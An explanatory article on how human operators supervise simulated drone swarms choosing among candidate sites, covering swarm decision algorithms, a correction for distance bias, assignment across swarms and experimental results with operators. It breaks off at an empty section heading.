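# How human operators assign targets to autonomous swarms: situation awareness and interface design

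## What does it mean to assign targets to a supervised swarm?

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate through local communication. Each robot follows simple rules about what it senses and what its neighbours transmit, and the group's behaviour emerges from those exchanges without a central computer directing each robot. Much of the early work copied flocking birds, schooling fish, ants and honeybees. Engineers have proposed drone swarms for search and rescue, environmental monitoring, exploration and military protection.

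Even a swarm that mostly runs itself usually has a human operator in charge. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, give three reasons: the operator can notice and compensate for the automation's shortcomings, may have information the robots don't receive, and can pass on changes in the mission's goals. This section covers one of the operator's jobs, helping to decide which swarm goes where.

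A target is a location that a swarm can choose. Drones that visit a target estimate its target value, a score for how good it is. A swarm's drones return to the hub to share what they have found and reach a decision. Support for a target is the share of the swarm's drones that currently favour it. A swarm makes a best-of-n decision when it picks one target from n candidates, aiming for the highest value. An allocation matches several swarms to several targets.

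Most of the evidence comes from simulated experiments in which a target is a site to occupy. The swarm chooses the site and moves its hub there. The word "target" can be misleading because it suggests something to shoot at, whereas nobody attacks anything in these experiments.

An operator needs situation awareness to intervene sensibly. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) follows the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley in defining it as perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen to them next.

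### From steering drones to supervising swarms

The most direct way to send drones somewhere is to steer them, but this takes more effort as the swarm grows. Kolling and colleagues describe the operator's effort in the notation that computer scientists use for the running time of algorithms. If every robot needs its own share of attention, effort is O(n), meaning it grows in proportion to the number of robots. If the operator must manually coordinate robots that depend on one another, as when several robots push one box, effort grows faster than that. If one command covers the whole group, such as a search region drawn on a map, effort is O(1), meaning it stays the same however many robots there are. The robots must then keep their own spacing and avoid collisions.

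An operator in charge of four swarms of 200 drones each can either steer 800 drones individually or supervise four groups. When supervising groups, the operator's workload depends on the number of swarms, since each may need its own command, and hardly at all on the number of drones.

*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) reports an experiment in which people influenced a flocking swarm through a robot that herds it. Direct remote driving gave participants the most control but demanded more mental effort, while task-level commands were more efficient. Participants proposed using task-level commands most of the time, with the option to take over manually when the swarm split or scattered unexpectedly. This leaves open how the operator would know when to take over.

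Two easily confused arrangements lie between steering everything and letting the swarm run on its own. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, place consent at level 5 and exception at level 6 of a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, on which level 1 is manual control and higher levels leave more to the machine. This one-level difference is large for a busy operator, because an action they don't respond to goes ahead under exception but not under consent.

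Kolling and colleagues put human-swarm systems at 7 or above on Sheridan's scale, but they note that a single number doesn't show how the autonomy is used. Much of it goes into coordinating the swarm's members, which need not reduce the operator's part in any particular decision. Drones can fly, search and stay together without help but still be unable to pick a target.

In *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020) tested both sorts of swarm, which they call collectives. In their baseline version, the drones found and assessed targets but could not recruit one another to support one, so the operator had to build up support for a target and then force the decision. In the other versions, the swarm could deliberate and choose by itself, and the operator stepped in only when it seemed worthwhile. Hussein and Abbass's four-step scheme separates the two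 cases more clearly than the ten-level scale does, because it has two levels between full autonomy and manual operation. The baseline fits the "human-oriented" level, where the swarm often relies on human instructions to decide. The other versions fit the "machine-oriented" level, where the swarm mostly acts alone and informs the person of important events.

A supervised swarm, as the term is used here, is one that decides unless the operator intervenes. This resembles management by exception, but a veto system typically announces a proposed action and waits for a set time, while these swarms do neither. Support for a target builds up among the drones, and the operator has to notice the build-up on a screen, judge whether the target is a good one, and act before the swarm decides.

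### The task that the main experiments share

Cody, Roundtree and Adams built a task around this situation, and the same group, based mainly at Oregon State University and the United States Military Academy, reused it in two papers. *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) used it to compare two displays, and *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) used it to study displays and swarm algorithms together. Much of the later argument relies on this task, so its rules need explaining in detail.

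In the set-up that Cody and colleagues describe, one operator supervises four swarms, each with 200 simulated drones. The swarms' hubs start at the corners of a square with 600 m sides, in an area of about 2 km². Each swarm may search only within 500 m of its hub, so the search areas overlap, as the experimenters intended. These distances imply that each swarm shares about 28% of its search circle with each neighbour along a side of the square, and a thin sliver with the swarm at the opposite corner.

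There are sixteen targets at first, four for each hub, at distances of 150, 250 or 350 m from it. Their values range from 0.7 to 1.0 (Roundtree and her co-authors use a scale with a maximum of 100), and every drone's estimate has a 10% error. A decision is easy when the best target is near the hub and hard when it is far away, because distant targets take longer to find and check, which puts them at a disadvantage in the swarm's algorithm.

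The operator sees the hubs from the start but not the targets. A target appears on the map only after a drone has found it and flown back to its hub, and its value appears only after at least two drones that favour it have returned. Early values fluctuate as more drones report. Meanwhile, the drones in the hub try to recruit each other to the targets they favour. According to Roundtree and colleagues, a swarm commits to a target when 30% of its drones (60) favour it, and sets off when 50% (100) do. The hub then moves to the target, which disappears from the map and is no longer available to other swarms. The swarm then starts its second decision, with a new 500 m circle to search from its new position.

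Each swarm is supposed to make two such moves, so a full round is eight decisions. A trial has two parts of roughly ten minutes each, one easy and one hard. Between them, the simulation resets with sixteen new targets. If a part runs past ten minutes, the experimenters end it once the team has made six decisions.

The instructions also told the operator to stop two hubs from moving to the same target. If two swarms went for the same target anyway, the first to arrive kept it and the other returned to its previous hub. Both moves still counted as decisions, so the later swarm used one up without gaining a target.

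Cody and colleagues made some optimistic assumptions about the technology. They assumed drones that fly at a constant 60 km/h for at least an hour and reliably pass messages over 30 m, but acknowledged that commercial rotor drones of the time could fly for about 25 minutes. The operators in their experiment were 28 people from in or near Vanderbilt University, mostly under 30, who got a short scripted introduction and five minutes of practice before each trial. The task is still a valid test of how people share a choice with a swarm, but its conditions were very different from those of a field trial.

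### Investigate, abandon, decide

The operator has three commands. Each names a swarm and a target and goes to the swarm's hub, because the designers did not want to assume that a person could communicate with every drone in flight.

The *investigate* command turns ten uncommitted drones, 5% of the swarm, into supporters of the named target. The operator can repeat it, and six commands would take a target from no support to the 30% mark if no drones joined or left on their own. In practice, the new supporters go off to assess the target and then either return to recruit others or drop it, so the command's effect depends on what the swarm does next. The interface rejects the command for targets outside the swarm's range.

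A single *abandon* command makes a swarm ignore a target until the operator cancels the command or the swarm completes its decision. Drones in the hub that supported the target become uncommitted again. The command applies to only one swarm, so if the operator tells the first swarm to abandon Target 3, the other three swarms can still choose it. The interface rejects the command when fewer than two drones favour the target, so an operator can't rule out a target before the swarm has properly looked at it.

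The *decide* command forces commitment by assigning just two drones, 1% of the swarm, to the named target. These convert others so quickly that the whole swarm soon moves. The command works only when at least 30% of the swarm already supports the target, so an operator who knows where the swarm should go cannot order it there immediately. A drone must first find the place, and enough others must favour it, whether or not the operator uses *investigate* to build that support.

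Removing an option takes a single click on the commit button, while promoting one can take several commands and some waiting. This difference probably influences how people behave, particularly when they are short of time.

### When the best target for one swarm is wrong for the group

Suppose two hubs have overlapping search areas. Hub I can reach target A, worth 100, and target B, worth 95. Hub II can reach only A and target C, worth 70. Each swarm's best target is A, but only one swarm can be assigned to it, which leaves three possible allocations.

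| Hub I goes to | Hub II goes to | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| A (100) | C (70) | 170 |
| B (95) | A (100) | 195 |
| B (95) | C (70) | 165 |

The second is the best by 25 points, and it requires Hub I to pass up its highest-value target. Hub I loses only 5 points without A because it has a good substitute, while Hub II, which has none, would lose 30.

This is a small instance of the assignment problem, which economists and operations researchers first studied as a matter of fitting workers to jobs. Gerkey and Matarić (2004), in *A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems*, showed that the simplest kind of task allocation among robots has the same structure. Put a whole swarm in the place of the single robot, let $v_{ij}$ be the value of target $j$ to swarm $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ equal 1 if swarm $i$ goes to target $j$ and 0 if it does not. The aim is then to

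$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_i \sum_j v_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_j x_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ for every swarm } i, \qquad \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1 \ \text{ for every target } j,$$

with $x_{ij} = 0$ whenever target $j$ is out of range of swarm $i$. The first condition gives every swarm exactly one target. The second allows at most one swarm per target.

A greedy procedure repeatedly assigns the most valuable remaining pairing of swarm and target, then removes both from the list. This shortcut can miss the best overall assignment because it ignores the value of the targets left for the other swarms. In the example, A is worth 100 to either hub, so the first step is a tie and the procedure might choose correctly by chance. But if Hub I's drones report A at 101, well within a 10% error, the procedure always assigns A to Hub I and the total is about 170.

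Gerkey and Matarić cite a proof that greedy assignment always achieves at least half of the best possible total. In the two-hub example it achieves 87%. But if C is removed, leaving Hub II with no other target, and B's value is raised to 99, greedy assignment may collect only 100 of a possible 199, so the bound is tight or nearly so. The possible loss is much smaller in the laboratory task, where all targets are worth between 0.7 and 1.0. As long as every swarm finds a free target, even the worst allocation achieves at least 70% of the best total.

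When two swarms have the same best target, comparing how much worse each one's second-best target is gives the right assignment. With four swarms it may not, because their second-best targets can also coincide, and the operator then has to compare whole allocations. Four swarms can be assigned to sixteen targets, one target each, in 43,680 ways before range limits rule some out. No one can compare that many mentally, but a computer can easily find the best one. Gerkey and Matarić ran the Hungarian method, a standard exact procedure, on a desktop processor that was already modest in 2004, and it solved problems with tens of robots and tasks in under a millisecond.

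The values the formula needs are hard to obtain. Targets turn up one at a time, their values are noisy, and a swarm that moves leaves its old surroundings behind. When tasks arrive singly and assignments cannot be revised, the guarantee for the greedy rule drops to a third of what perfect foresight would have achieved, and Gerkey and Matarić report that no other rule has a better guarantee. The swarm task is a little easier, since an operator can redirect a swarm until it commits. That makes it worth holding Hub I back for a while to see what Hub II finds, although this slows the decision. The second move also complicates the choice, because a site worth 95 with several good targets around it could serve a swarm better over two moves than a site worth 100 at the edge of the map with nothing nearby.

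The swarms can't work this out themselves, because drones exchange opinions only within their own hub and each swarm looks for its own best target. Only the operator, who has all four swarms on one screen, can see that Hub I should leave A alone. Using the three commands, the operator would tell Hub I to abandon A and investigate B, send Hub II investigate commands for A, and then send it a decide command once its support for A reached 30%. This would look like a mistake to an observer watching only Hub I, because the operator would be overruling a swarm that had correctly found the best site in range.

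The main measure in these experiments has a similar limitation. Cody and colleagues counted a decision as correct when a swarm moved to the highest-valued target within its search area. If Hub I takes A first and Hub II then takes C, the best target it has left, both decisions are correct and the total value is 170. If Hub II takes A first and Hub I then takes B, both decisions are again correct, but the total is 195. If Hub I moves to B while A is still open, the score drops, even though the final allocation is the better one. High success rates in this task therefore show that operators and swarms together find good targets one swarm at a time. They are much weaker evidence that operators allocate well across swarms.

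Outside the laboratory, an operator may have other reasons to refuse the top-scoring target. Gerkey and Matarić call an allocation optimal only relative to the information available in the system, and warn that leaving a relevant factor out of the scores can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic". An operator who knows that the road to a site has flooded should overrule a score that ignores road conditions. The volunteers had no such knowledge. Roundtree and colleagues told them to help each swarm reach its highest-valued target, twice in a row, so the main sound reason to turn a swarm away from that target was that the target was better assigned to another swarm.

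## How does a swarm choose a target by itself, and what does interaction delay change?

Honeybees looking for a new nest have much the same problem as a drone swarm with several targets in range. Scouts return from different places, each with a rough impression of one site, and the colony must settle on one without any bee comparing them all. Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, turned biologists' model of this process into rules that individual robots can follow. Cody and colleagues adapted those rules for their drones to make their original model. They also tested a corrected version, because the original tends to choose nearby targets.

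### From exploring to moving

At the start of a decision, no drone favours any target. Drones leave the hub and fly partly random paths until they find a target or give up and return. A drone that finds a target may adopt it as its favourite, and is more likely to do so the higher the target's value. It then flies back to the hub. Drones exchange opinions only inside the hub, where they keep moving so that each meets different neighbours.

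Supporters of a target recruit uncommitted drones there. In each time step, an uncommitted drone in the hub joins target $i$ with probability

$$P_{\rho_i} = \frac{v_i N_i}{N}$$

where $v_i$ is the value of the target on a scale from 0 to 1, $N_i$ is the number of drones that support it and $N$ is the number of drones in the swarm. If 40 of 200 drones support a target worth 1.0, the probability is 0.20. For a target worth 0.7 with the same support it is 0.14. Good targets therefore gain supporters faster, but so do targets that already have many, which means that a small early lead tends to grow.

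A recruit flies to the target and makes its own estimate of the target's value before returning to recruit others. This limits the spread of errors. Talamali, Marshall and colleagues (2019), in *Improving collective decision accuracy via time-varying cross-inhibition*, simulated robots that passed on each other's value estimates instead. Those swarms decided fastest, but one robot's overestimate could spread through the whole swarm, and their decisions were often wrong.

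A drone assessing a target abandons it with probability $\alpha / v_i$, where $\alpha$ is a minimum abandonment rate and $v_i$ is the target's value. A target worth 0.7 therefore loses supporters this way about 1.4 times as fast as one worth 1.0.

Supporters of different targets also inhibit each other. A drone in the hub that favours target $i$ drops it with probability

$$P_{\sigma_{\neg i}} = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{v_j N_j}{N}$$

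where the sum runs over all the other targets $j$. If the only rival is worth 0.7 and has 60 supporters out of 200 drones, the probability is 0.21. The inhibited drone does not join the rival. It becomes uncommitted and goes exploring again, and another drone may recruit it later. Bees do something similar with a "stop signal", and Reina and colleagues kept it because it lets a swarm break a deadlock between equally good options.

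A drone can recruit and inhibit only while it is in the hub, so travel matters. A drone that is visiting target $i$ becomes available in the hub again with probability

$$P^{I}_{i} = \frac{1}{\tau_i}$$

per time step, where $\tau_i$ is the round-trip time to the target and the superscript $I$ stands for "interactive". If the round trip takes 18 seconds, the drone is away for 18 seconds on average. Stays in the hub are much shorter. Drones leave it at nine times the rate at which an average traveller returns, so at any moment only about a tenth of the swarm is there to exchange opinions.

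The swarm also needs a way to stop deliberating. Each drone remembers its last 15 messages and detects a quorum when all 15 came from drones in the same state that support the same target. This test is hard to pass. If messages are independent, the chance that all 15 support a given target is about 21% when 90% of messages support it, and about 0.5% when 70% do. But a single drone that detects a quorum is enough to start the process, because it commits to the target, stays in the hub and converts the drones it meets. The operator's *decide* command therefore needs only two drones.

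Once committed drones detect a quorum among themselves, they prepare to leave. A second quorum, or a long enough silence, starts the flight. At the new site, the drones wait for a final quorum before they all become uncommitted and begin the next decision. Without these checks, some drones could leave while others were still deciding where to go.

### Why nearby targets win

Distance affects the swarm's choice even though the recruitment formula doesn't include it. *Discrete Consensus Decisions in Human-Collective Teams* (Cody, 2018) describes environmental bias as a pull towards the options that are easiest to find, evaluate and reach, which may not be the best ones.

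Suppose a target worth 0.7 lies 150 m from the hub and a target worth 1.0 lies 350 m away. At 60 km/h, the round trips take 18 and 42 seconds. For simplicity, assume that both targets have equal numbers of supporters, and ignore discovery, abandonment and time in the hub. Each supporter then gets one chance to recruit per trip, with a strength proportional to the target's value. The recruiting rate is 0.7/18 per second, or 2.3 per minute, for the near target and 1.0/42 per second, or 1.4 per minute, for the far one. Supporters of the worse target therefore recruit and inhibit about 1.6 times as fast, and the gap widens because every recruit adds to $N_i$.

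The far target is 2.33 times as far away as the near one, so on this calculation it would have to be worth 2.33 times as much to match it. The widest gap in the experiments, 1.0 against 0.7, is a factor of only 1.43. In hard decisions, the original model therefore starts with a bias toward the near target that is too large for any target in the experiments to overcome.

Distant targets are also harder to discover. Cody and colleagues fitted a curve to 50 simulations of exploring drones to estimate how the chance of finding a target falls with distance. They don't give a unit for distance, but their constants make sense only if it is about 100 m (in metres, drones would almost never find anything). If so, drones are about four times as likely to discover a target at 150 m as an equally good one at 350 m. Distant targets also lose more supporters, because the abandonment rate applies to each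 metre travelled.

Reina and colleagues had already tested a similar choice, between a target worth 0.7 at 1.5 m and one worth 1.0 at 2.5 m, and their 500 simulated robots converged on the better, more distant target. The return rule probably explains much of the difference. Their robots returned with a fixed probability of 0.001 per second, so they stayed away for about 1,000 seconds on average, whichever target they favoured. The round trips, at 1 cm per second, took only 300 and 500 seconds. Because all the robots stayed away for so long, travel time hardly mattered, and the remaining bias came mainly from quicker discovery of the near target. Cody and colleagues replaced the fixed probability with one based on the actual trip, which brings drones back sooner but lets distance affect the competition. Their distances also differed more, at a ratio of 2.33 to 1 instead of 1.67 to 1. The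 "original model" in the operator experiments is therefore more sensitive to distance than the algorithm it came from.

Whether this bias is a fault depends on what the target values include. If flying far uses scarce battery power, preferring near targets may be correct. Cody and colleagues scored decisions on value alone, so in their task any preference for near targets that overrides value is an error.

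### The two corrections

The corrected model uses interaction delay and interaction frequency modulation. Interaction delay makes a supporter wait in the hub before it starts recruiting, and supporters of near targets generally wait longest. A drone back from visiting target $i$ stops waiting in each time step with probability

$$P_{R_i} = \frac{v_i}{\tau_{max} - \tau_i}$$

where $\tau_{max}$ is the round-trip time to the edge of the search area. The average wait is the inverse of this, $(\tau_{max} - \tau_i)/v_i$. With a 500 m limit, $\tau_{max}$ is 60 seconds. Supporters of the near target in the example wait (60 − 18)/0.7 = 60 seconds, and supporters of the far one wait (60 − 42)/1.0 = 18 seconds. Trip and wait together take 78 seconds for the near target and 60 for the far one.

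If every target were worth 1.0, trip and wait would add up to 60 seconds at any distance, so travel time would give no target an advantage. Dividing by the value makes the wait longer for poor targets, especially close ones. A target worth 0.7 has a cycle of 78 seconds at 150 m but 68 seconds at 350 m, so among equally poor targets the delay slightly favours the distant one.

Waiting drones can't recruit, but supporters of other targets can still inhibit them. A near target with a long wait therefore loses some of its supporters, in addition to the delay in recruiting. Drones that have just discovered a target have a separate wait, which depends on how hard targets at that distance are to find. In the example, this wait is a little over twice as long for the near target.

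Frequency modulation changes how often supporters send recruiting and inhibiting messages once they are active. Recruitment becomes

$$P^{M}_{\rho_i} = \frac{M_i v_i N_i}{N}, \qquad M_i = \frac{d_i}{d_{min}}$$

where $d_i$ is the target's distance from the hub and $d_{min}$ is the smallest target distance. The same multiplier applies to each rival in the inhibition formula. With $d_{min}$ at 150 m, $M_i$ is 1 for the near target and 2.33 for the far one. Trip time grows in proportion to distance, so the multiplier exactly cancels the travel penalty in the simplified example, and only the difference in value remains.

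The table applies each correction to that example. Rates are value-weighted chances to recruit, per supporter per minute.

| Correction | Near target (0.7 at 150 m) | Far target (1.0 at 350 m) | Which recruits faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.43 | Near, 1.6 times |
| Interaction delay only | 0.54 | 1.00 | Far, 1.9 times |
| Frequency modulation only | 2.33 | 3.33 | Far, 1.4 times |
| Both | 0.54 | 2.33 | Far, 4.3 times |

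Together, the two corrections do much more than cancel the travel penalty, which could hurt in an easy decision. If the target worth 1.0 is at 150 m and the one worth 0.7 is at 350 m, the same calculation shows the worse target recruiting about 1.4 times as fast as the better one. The simulated swarms still got most easy decisions right, so the near target's advantage in discovery, which the calculation leaves out, must offset much of this effect.

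The table also suggests why delay slows a swarm down. With delay alone, supporters of both targets recruit more slowly than they do without it. The waits also depend on the size of the permitted search area, even if every target is close to the hub. If the limit were 1 km instead of 500 m, supporters in the example would wait about 146 and 78 seconds instead of 60 and 18. A designer who set a larger search radius than needed would therefore slow every decision. The drones also need to know how far away their target is, which is easy in a simulator but harder wherever positioning is unreliable.

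### How the two models did without an operator

Cody and colleagues ran each model ten times on each of 28 randomly generated trials, with no person involved. They timed each decision until the swarm had finished moving.

| | Original model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all decisions | 52.1% | 74.6% |
| Correct, easy decisions | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| Correct, hard decisions | 6.8% | 64.0% |
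| Average time, all decisions | 2.46 min | 4.79 min |
| Average time, easy decisions | 2.18 min | 4.17 min |
| Average time, hard decisions | 3.20 min | 5.77 min |

The paper's summary describes the corrected model as "57% more accurate" on hard decisions, meaning 57 percentage points. The corrected model was right 64.0% of the time, up from 6.8%, which is more than nine times as often.

A score of 6.8% is much worse than guessing, since each hub starts with four targets around it and a swarm that picked one at random would be right about a quarter of the time. The original model was steering swarms away from the best target when it was far away. Cody and colleagues report that swarms quickly chose a poor target nearby even after discovering the best one, so drones failing to find the best target doesn't fully explain the low score. This fits the travel-time calculation, in which the far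 target loses the competition for recruits even with equal support.

When the decision was hard, swarms under the original model were more often right if they took longer, with a correlation of 0.44 between decision time and success. In the other cases, longer decisions tended to be worse. A plausible explanation is that extra time in a hard decision lets support for the distant target catch up, while a long easy decision is a sign that something has already gone wrong.

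The results split by difficulty are more informative than the overall figures. After a swarm's first move, the difficulty of its next decision depends on where it has ended up, so the two models may have faced different mixtures of easy and hard decisions. The measure is also all or nothing, so settling for 0.9 when 1.0 was available counts as a failure, just as settling for 0.7 does.

The corrected model is slower than the original but more accurate. On the overall averages, a swarm using the original model would make about 24 decisions an hour and get 12.7 right, while a swarm using the corrected model would make 12.5 and get 9.3 right. The original is better if mistakes do little harm and the swarm can try again. On hard decisions alone, however, a swarm would get 1.3 right an hour with the original model and 6.7 with the corrected one. The correction is therefore worth the extra time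 when decisions are hard or a wrong move has serious consequences.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from interaction delay, because the experiment tested the two corrections only together. In the simplified calculation, frequency modulation alone removes the travel penalty without adding a wait. A swarm with only that correction might keep much of the accuracy and take less time, though the near target would still have a head start because it is discovered sooner. The operator experiments also compare only the original model with the model that has both corrections. In those experiments, people improved the accuracy of both models.

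### Other ways to deal with the bias

Talamali and colleagues had proposed a different kind of waiting, which Cody and colleagues mention as a possible way to speed up decisions. It addresses a trade-off in how strongly robots should influence one another. With weak interaction, the swarm chooses accurately when one option is clearly better but gets stuck when options are similar. The swarm always decides if interaction is strong, but the first option found can spread before the robots have found the others.

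Their solution is for robots to send no messages at first and then interact strongly. A robot starts sending messages at time $\tau_0 v_{max}/\hat{v}_i$, where $\tau_0$ is a waiting time that the designer chooses, $v_{max}$ is the highest possible value and $\hat{v}_i$ is the robot's estimate of its option's value. With $\tau_0$ at 50 minutes, as in their robot simulations, supporters of an option with the highest possible value start after 50 minutes, and supporters of an option worth 90% of that start about five and a half minutes later. These times are long because the simulated robots were Kilobots, small laboratory machines that move at about 1 cm per second. The 200-robot swarms became more accurate, and most decided within a few minutes of the end of the silent period.

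This wait depends on value, not distance, so robots wouldn't need to know how far away anything is. It should also help distant targets, because drones would have time to find them before recruitment begins. But Talamali and colleagues did not test this, because they placed all their options at the same distance from the centre of the arena. Supporters of a near target would still make shorter trips once the wait ended. The wait also needs tuning so that it is long enough for robots to find the options before they start interacting, but not so long that the swarm wastes time.

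*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2026) looks at bias more generally. It uses the term "antagonistic bias" for influences that favour the worse option, including environments where the best option is the hardest to find. The study compared two rules for what a robot does when it meets a neighbour with a different opinion. Under direct switching, the robot adopts the neighbour's opinion, while under cross-inhibition, which both of Cody's models use, it becomes uncommitted first. The study combined mathematical models and simulations with 24 experiments on 50 physical robots. The robots moved over a floor of red and blue tiles, and occasionally a robot ignored its neighbours and took up the option that matched the tile beneath it. The researchers could therefore bias the swarm against the better option by making the worse option's colour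 more common.

Direct switching could leave a swarm unable to decide. In one case, the worse option was 92% as good as the better one, and one opinion update in ten came from the robot's own surroundings. When about three quarters of those updates favoured the worse option, the swarm split evenly. Swarms using cross-inhibition reached a clear majority at every level of bias in that comparison, and generally did so faster, but the majority was sometimes for the worse option. *Non-linear inhibitory responses enhance performance in collective decision-making* (2024) describes the same trade-off, in which cross-inhibition gives up some accuracy for stability, so a swarm can settle firmly on an option even if it is not the best.

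A supervisor can therefore take strong support for a target as a sign that the swarm is close to a decision, but it is much weaker evidence that the decision is good. Adding drones probably won't fix the problem either. Zakir and colleagues found that larger swarms using cross-inhibition chose the worse option less often, but they tested this without any bias, where mistakes come from random fluctuations that average out in a big group. A bias pushes in the same direction however many drones there are, so a larger swarm might just follow it more consistently.

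Zakir and colleagues varied how often robots encountered each option but not how far they had to travel to assess it. Their results support the choice of cross-inhibition in Cody's models but don't show whether interaction delay is a good way to correct for travel distance.

### Can a supervisor tell early where a swarm is heading?

In principle, a computer could use the drones' current state to estimate how likely the swarm is to end up at its best target, which could help an operator spot a bad choice in time.

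Jain, Dwivedi and colleagues (2024) took a first step towards this in *Performance Prediction of Hub-Based Swarms*. They described a swarm's state by listing what every drone is doing and the quality of the site it favours, without recording which drone is which. Each distinct state becomes a point in a network, with links to the states that can follow it. In a small test with ten simulated agents and two sites, of quality 1.0 and 0.5, the swarm chose the better site in 348 of 500 runs. For each state, the researchers calculated the share of runs passing through it that succeeded. States with similar chances of success tended to fall into the same clusters, so a swarm's state in mid-decision contains information about the outcome.

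Counting runs like this becomes impossible as swarms grow. In Cody's original model with four targets, a deliberating drone can be uncommitted or favour one of the targets, and can be inside or outside the hub, which makes ten possible conditions. Even ignoring their positions, ten drones can be spread over these conditions in about 92,000 ways, and 200 drones in about 1.8 quadrillion.

Jain and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to compress each state into three numbers, so that states which follow one another end up close together. They applied it to swarms of five and ten agents choosing among two to four sites. Successful and failed endings formed separate groups in some regions and overlapped in others, where the outcome remained uncertain. They judged this by eye and did not measure how accurately the method predicts a new run. They suggest it could help a person regulate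 a swarm, but no operator used it in their experiments, and their swarms of up to ten agents were much smaller than four swarms of 200.

There may also be a limit to how early any forecast can work. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026) followed a swarm of 100 Kilobots, some of which sent no signals, as it chose between two sites. One site gained its lead slowly, over hundreds of time steps. Runs differed most at about step 305, and the median run passed the researchers' threshold for a decision at about step 300. Before then, the pull towards either site was weak and chance events could still decide the outcome. If drone swarms behave in the same way, a forecast based only on current support would become reliable at about the point when it was too late for the operator to use it.

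Environmental bias is the exception because it makes some outcomes predictable from the map. Swarms using the original model chose the wrong target 93% of the time when the best one was far from the hub, so someone who knew only those two conditions could usually have predicted the error before any drone took off.

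## How much does a human operator improve the swarm's choice?

An operator who sees every discovered target and its value on one screen should be able to catch errors caused by distance. Cody and colleagues tested this with 28 operators, each of whom supervised four swarms in three trials of about 20 minutes. One trial used the original model, one used the corrected ("bias-reducing") model, and one used the baseline, in which a swarm cannot decide without the operator.

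### What the operators added

| With an operator | Original model | Corrected model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all decisions | 78.6% | 88.4% | 92.9% |
| Correct, easy decisions | 95.3% | 94.4% | 95.9% |
| Correct, hard decisions | 56.3% | 81.4% | 88.5% |
| Average time, all decisions | 3.01 min | 3.97 min | 5.32 min |
| Average time, easy decisions | 2.10 min | 3.37 min | 4.67 min |
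| Average time, hard decisions | 4.22 min | 4.67 min | 6.24 min |
| Commands per decision per minute | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| Interventions per operator | 4.79 | 2.21 | 5.00 |

Operators helped most where the swarm was weakest. In hard decisions, they raised the original model's success rate from 6.8% to 56.3% and the corrected model's from 64.0% to 81.4%. In easy decisions, all three models ended up at about 95%, so the choice of model hardly affected accuracy, though it did affect speed.

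The corrected model alone was more accurate on hard decisions than the original model with an operator (64.0% against 56.3%), but it took longer (5.77 minutes per decision against 4.22). Combining the corrected model with an operator worked better than either change alone.

Operators also slowed the original model's hard decisions by about a minute, which gave distant targets time to gain support. With the corrected model, they shortened hard decisions from 5.77 to 4.67 minutes and made them more accurate. The *decide* command probably accounts for much of the time saved, because it lets an operator end the deliberation well before the swarm would detect a quorum by itself.

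Speed and accuracy still trade off when an operator is in charge. Based on the overall averages, a swarm would make 15.7 correct and 4.3 wrong moves an hour under the original model, 13.4 and 1.8 under the corrected model, and 10.5 and 0.8 under the baseline. If most decisions are hard, the corrected model produces the most correct moves an hour, with 10.5 compared with 8.0 for the original and 8.5 for the baseline.

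### What the improvement cost

The baseline needed about 7 commands per decision, compared with 2.6 for the corrected model and 1.7 for the original model. These are estimates, calculated by multiplying the command rates by the average decision times. An operator supervising four swarms with the baseline issued a command about every 11 seconds.

Much of that work came from the design of the commands. Baseline operators averaged about 5.7 *investigate* and 1.2 *decide* commands per decision, close to the six and one needed to move a swarm to a target that starts with no support. A system that let the operator send a swarm straight to a discovered target would need fewer clicks and might be much faster. The experiment shows that this form of human control is slow, but other forms may not be.

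For the other two models, the command rate is misleading. Cody and colleagues conclude that teams using the corrected model needed less operator influence, even though those operators issued commands slightly more often than operators using the original. Other results support their conclusion. They defined an intervention as an *abandon* command for a target that already had at least 10% of the swarm's support, and operators intervened more than twice as often with the original model as with the corrected one. Success also rose with the command rate in the original model's hard decisions (a correlation of 0.58), whereas success with the corrected model did not depend on the command rate.

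The two measures are inconsistent, however. The reported rate of *abandon* commands under the original model, 0.02 per decision per minute, amounts to less than one per operator over twelve decisions. But operators averaged 4.79 interventions each, and an intervention is a kind of *abandon* command. The tables must count commands differently. The rates may leave out commands about targets the swarm did not finally choose. If so, they would miss many of the commands that turned the swarm away from a bad target. The difference in interventions between the original and corrected models is probably a better guide than the command rates.

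The intervention count measures something different for the baseline than for the other models. In the baseline, a target gains support only through discovery and the operator's own commands, so an operator who abandons a target may be changing their own mind. With the other models, an operator who does so is overruling a swarm that was building a consensus.

Operators found the baseline the least demanding, even though they issued the most commands with it. On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about perceived workload, they rated its mental demand at 16.5, against 22.2 for the original model and 23.6 for the corrected one. They also reported less time pressure with the baseline, where the swarm waits for the operator. Cody and colleagues suggest that sharing a decision with the swarm is harder than making it alone, because the operator has to keep track of what the swarm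 is doing and act before it commits.

In the herding experiment from *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, steering the helper took more effort than giving it task-level commands and worked less well. The 24 participants penned an average of about 10 of 25 simulated animals in 90 seconds when steering, compared with about 20 when giving commands. Steering needed constant attention, while operators giving task-level commands could issue one and turn to another swarm. Workload seems to depend less on how much a person controls than on how often they must act immediately. Ten of the 24 participants preferred to steer despite the lower scores.

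With the original model, the result also depended more on the operator. Operators who did better on a test of mentally rotating shapes had more success with its hard decisions (a correlation of 0.36), but the other versions showed no such link. Operators also did not clearly recognise which swarm needed more help. When they ranked the three versions for performance at the end, 14 put the original model first and 14 put it last.

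### How strong is the comparison?

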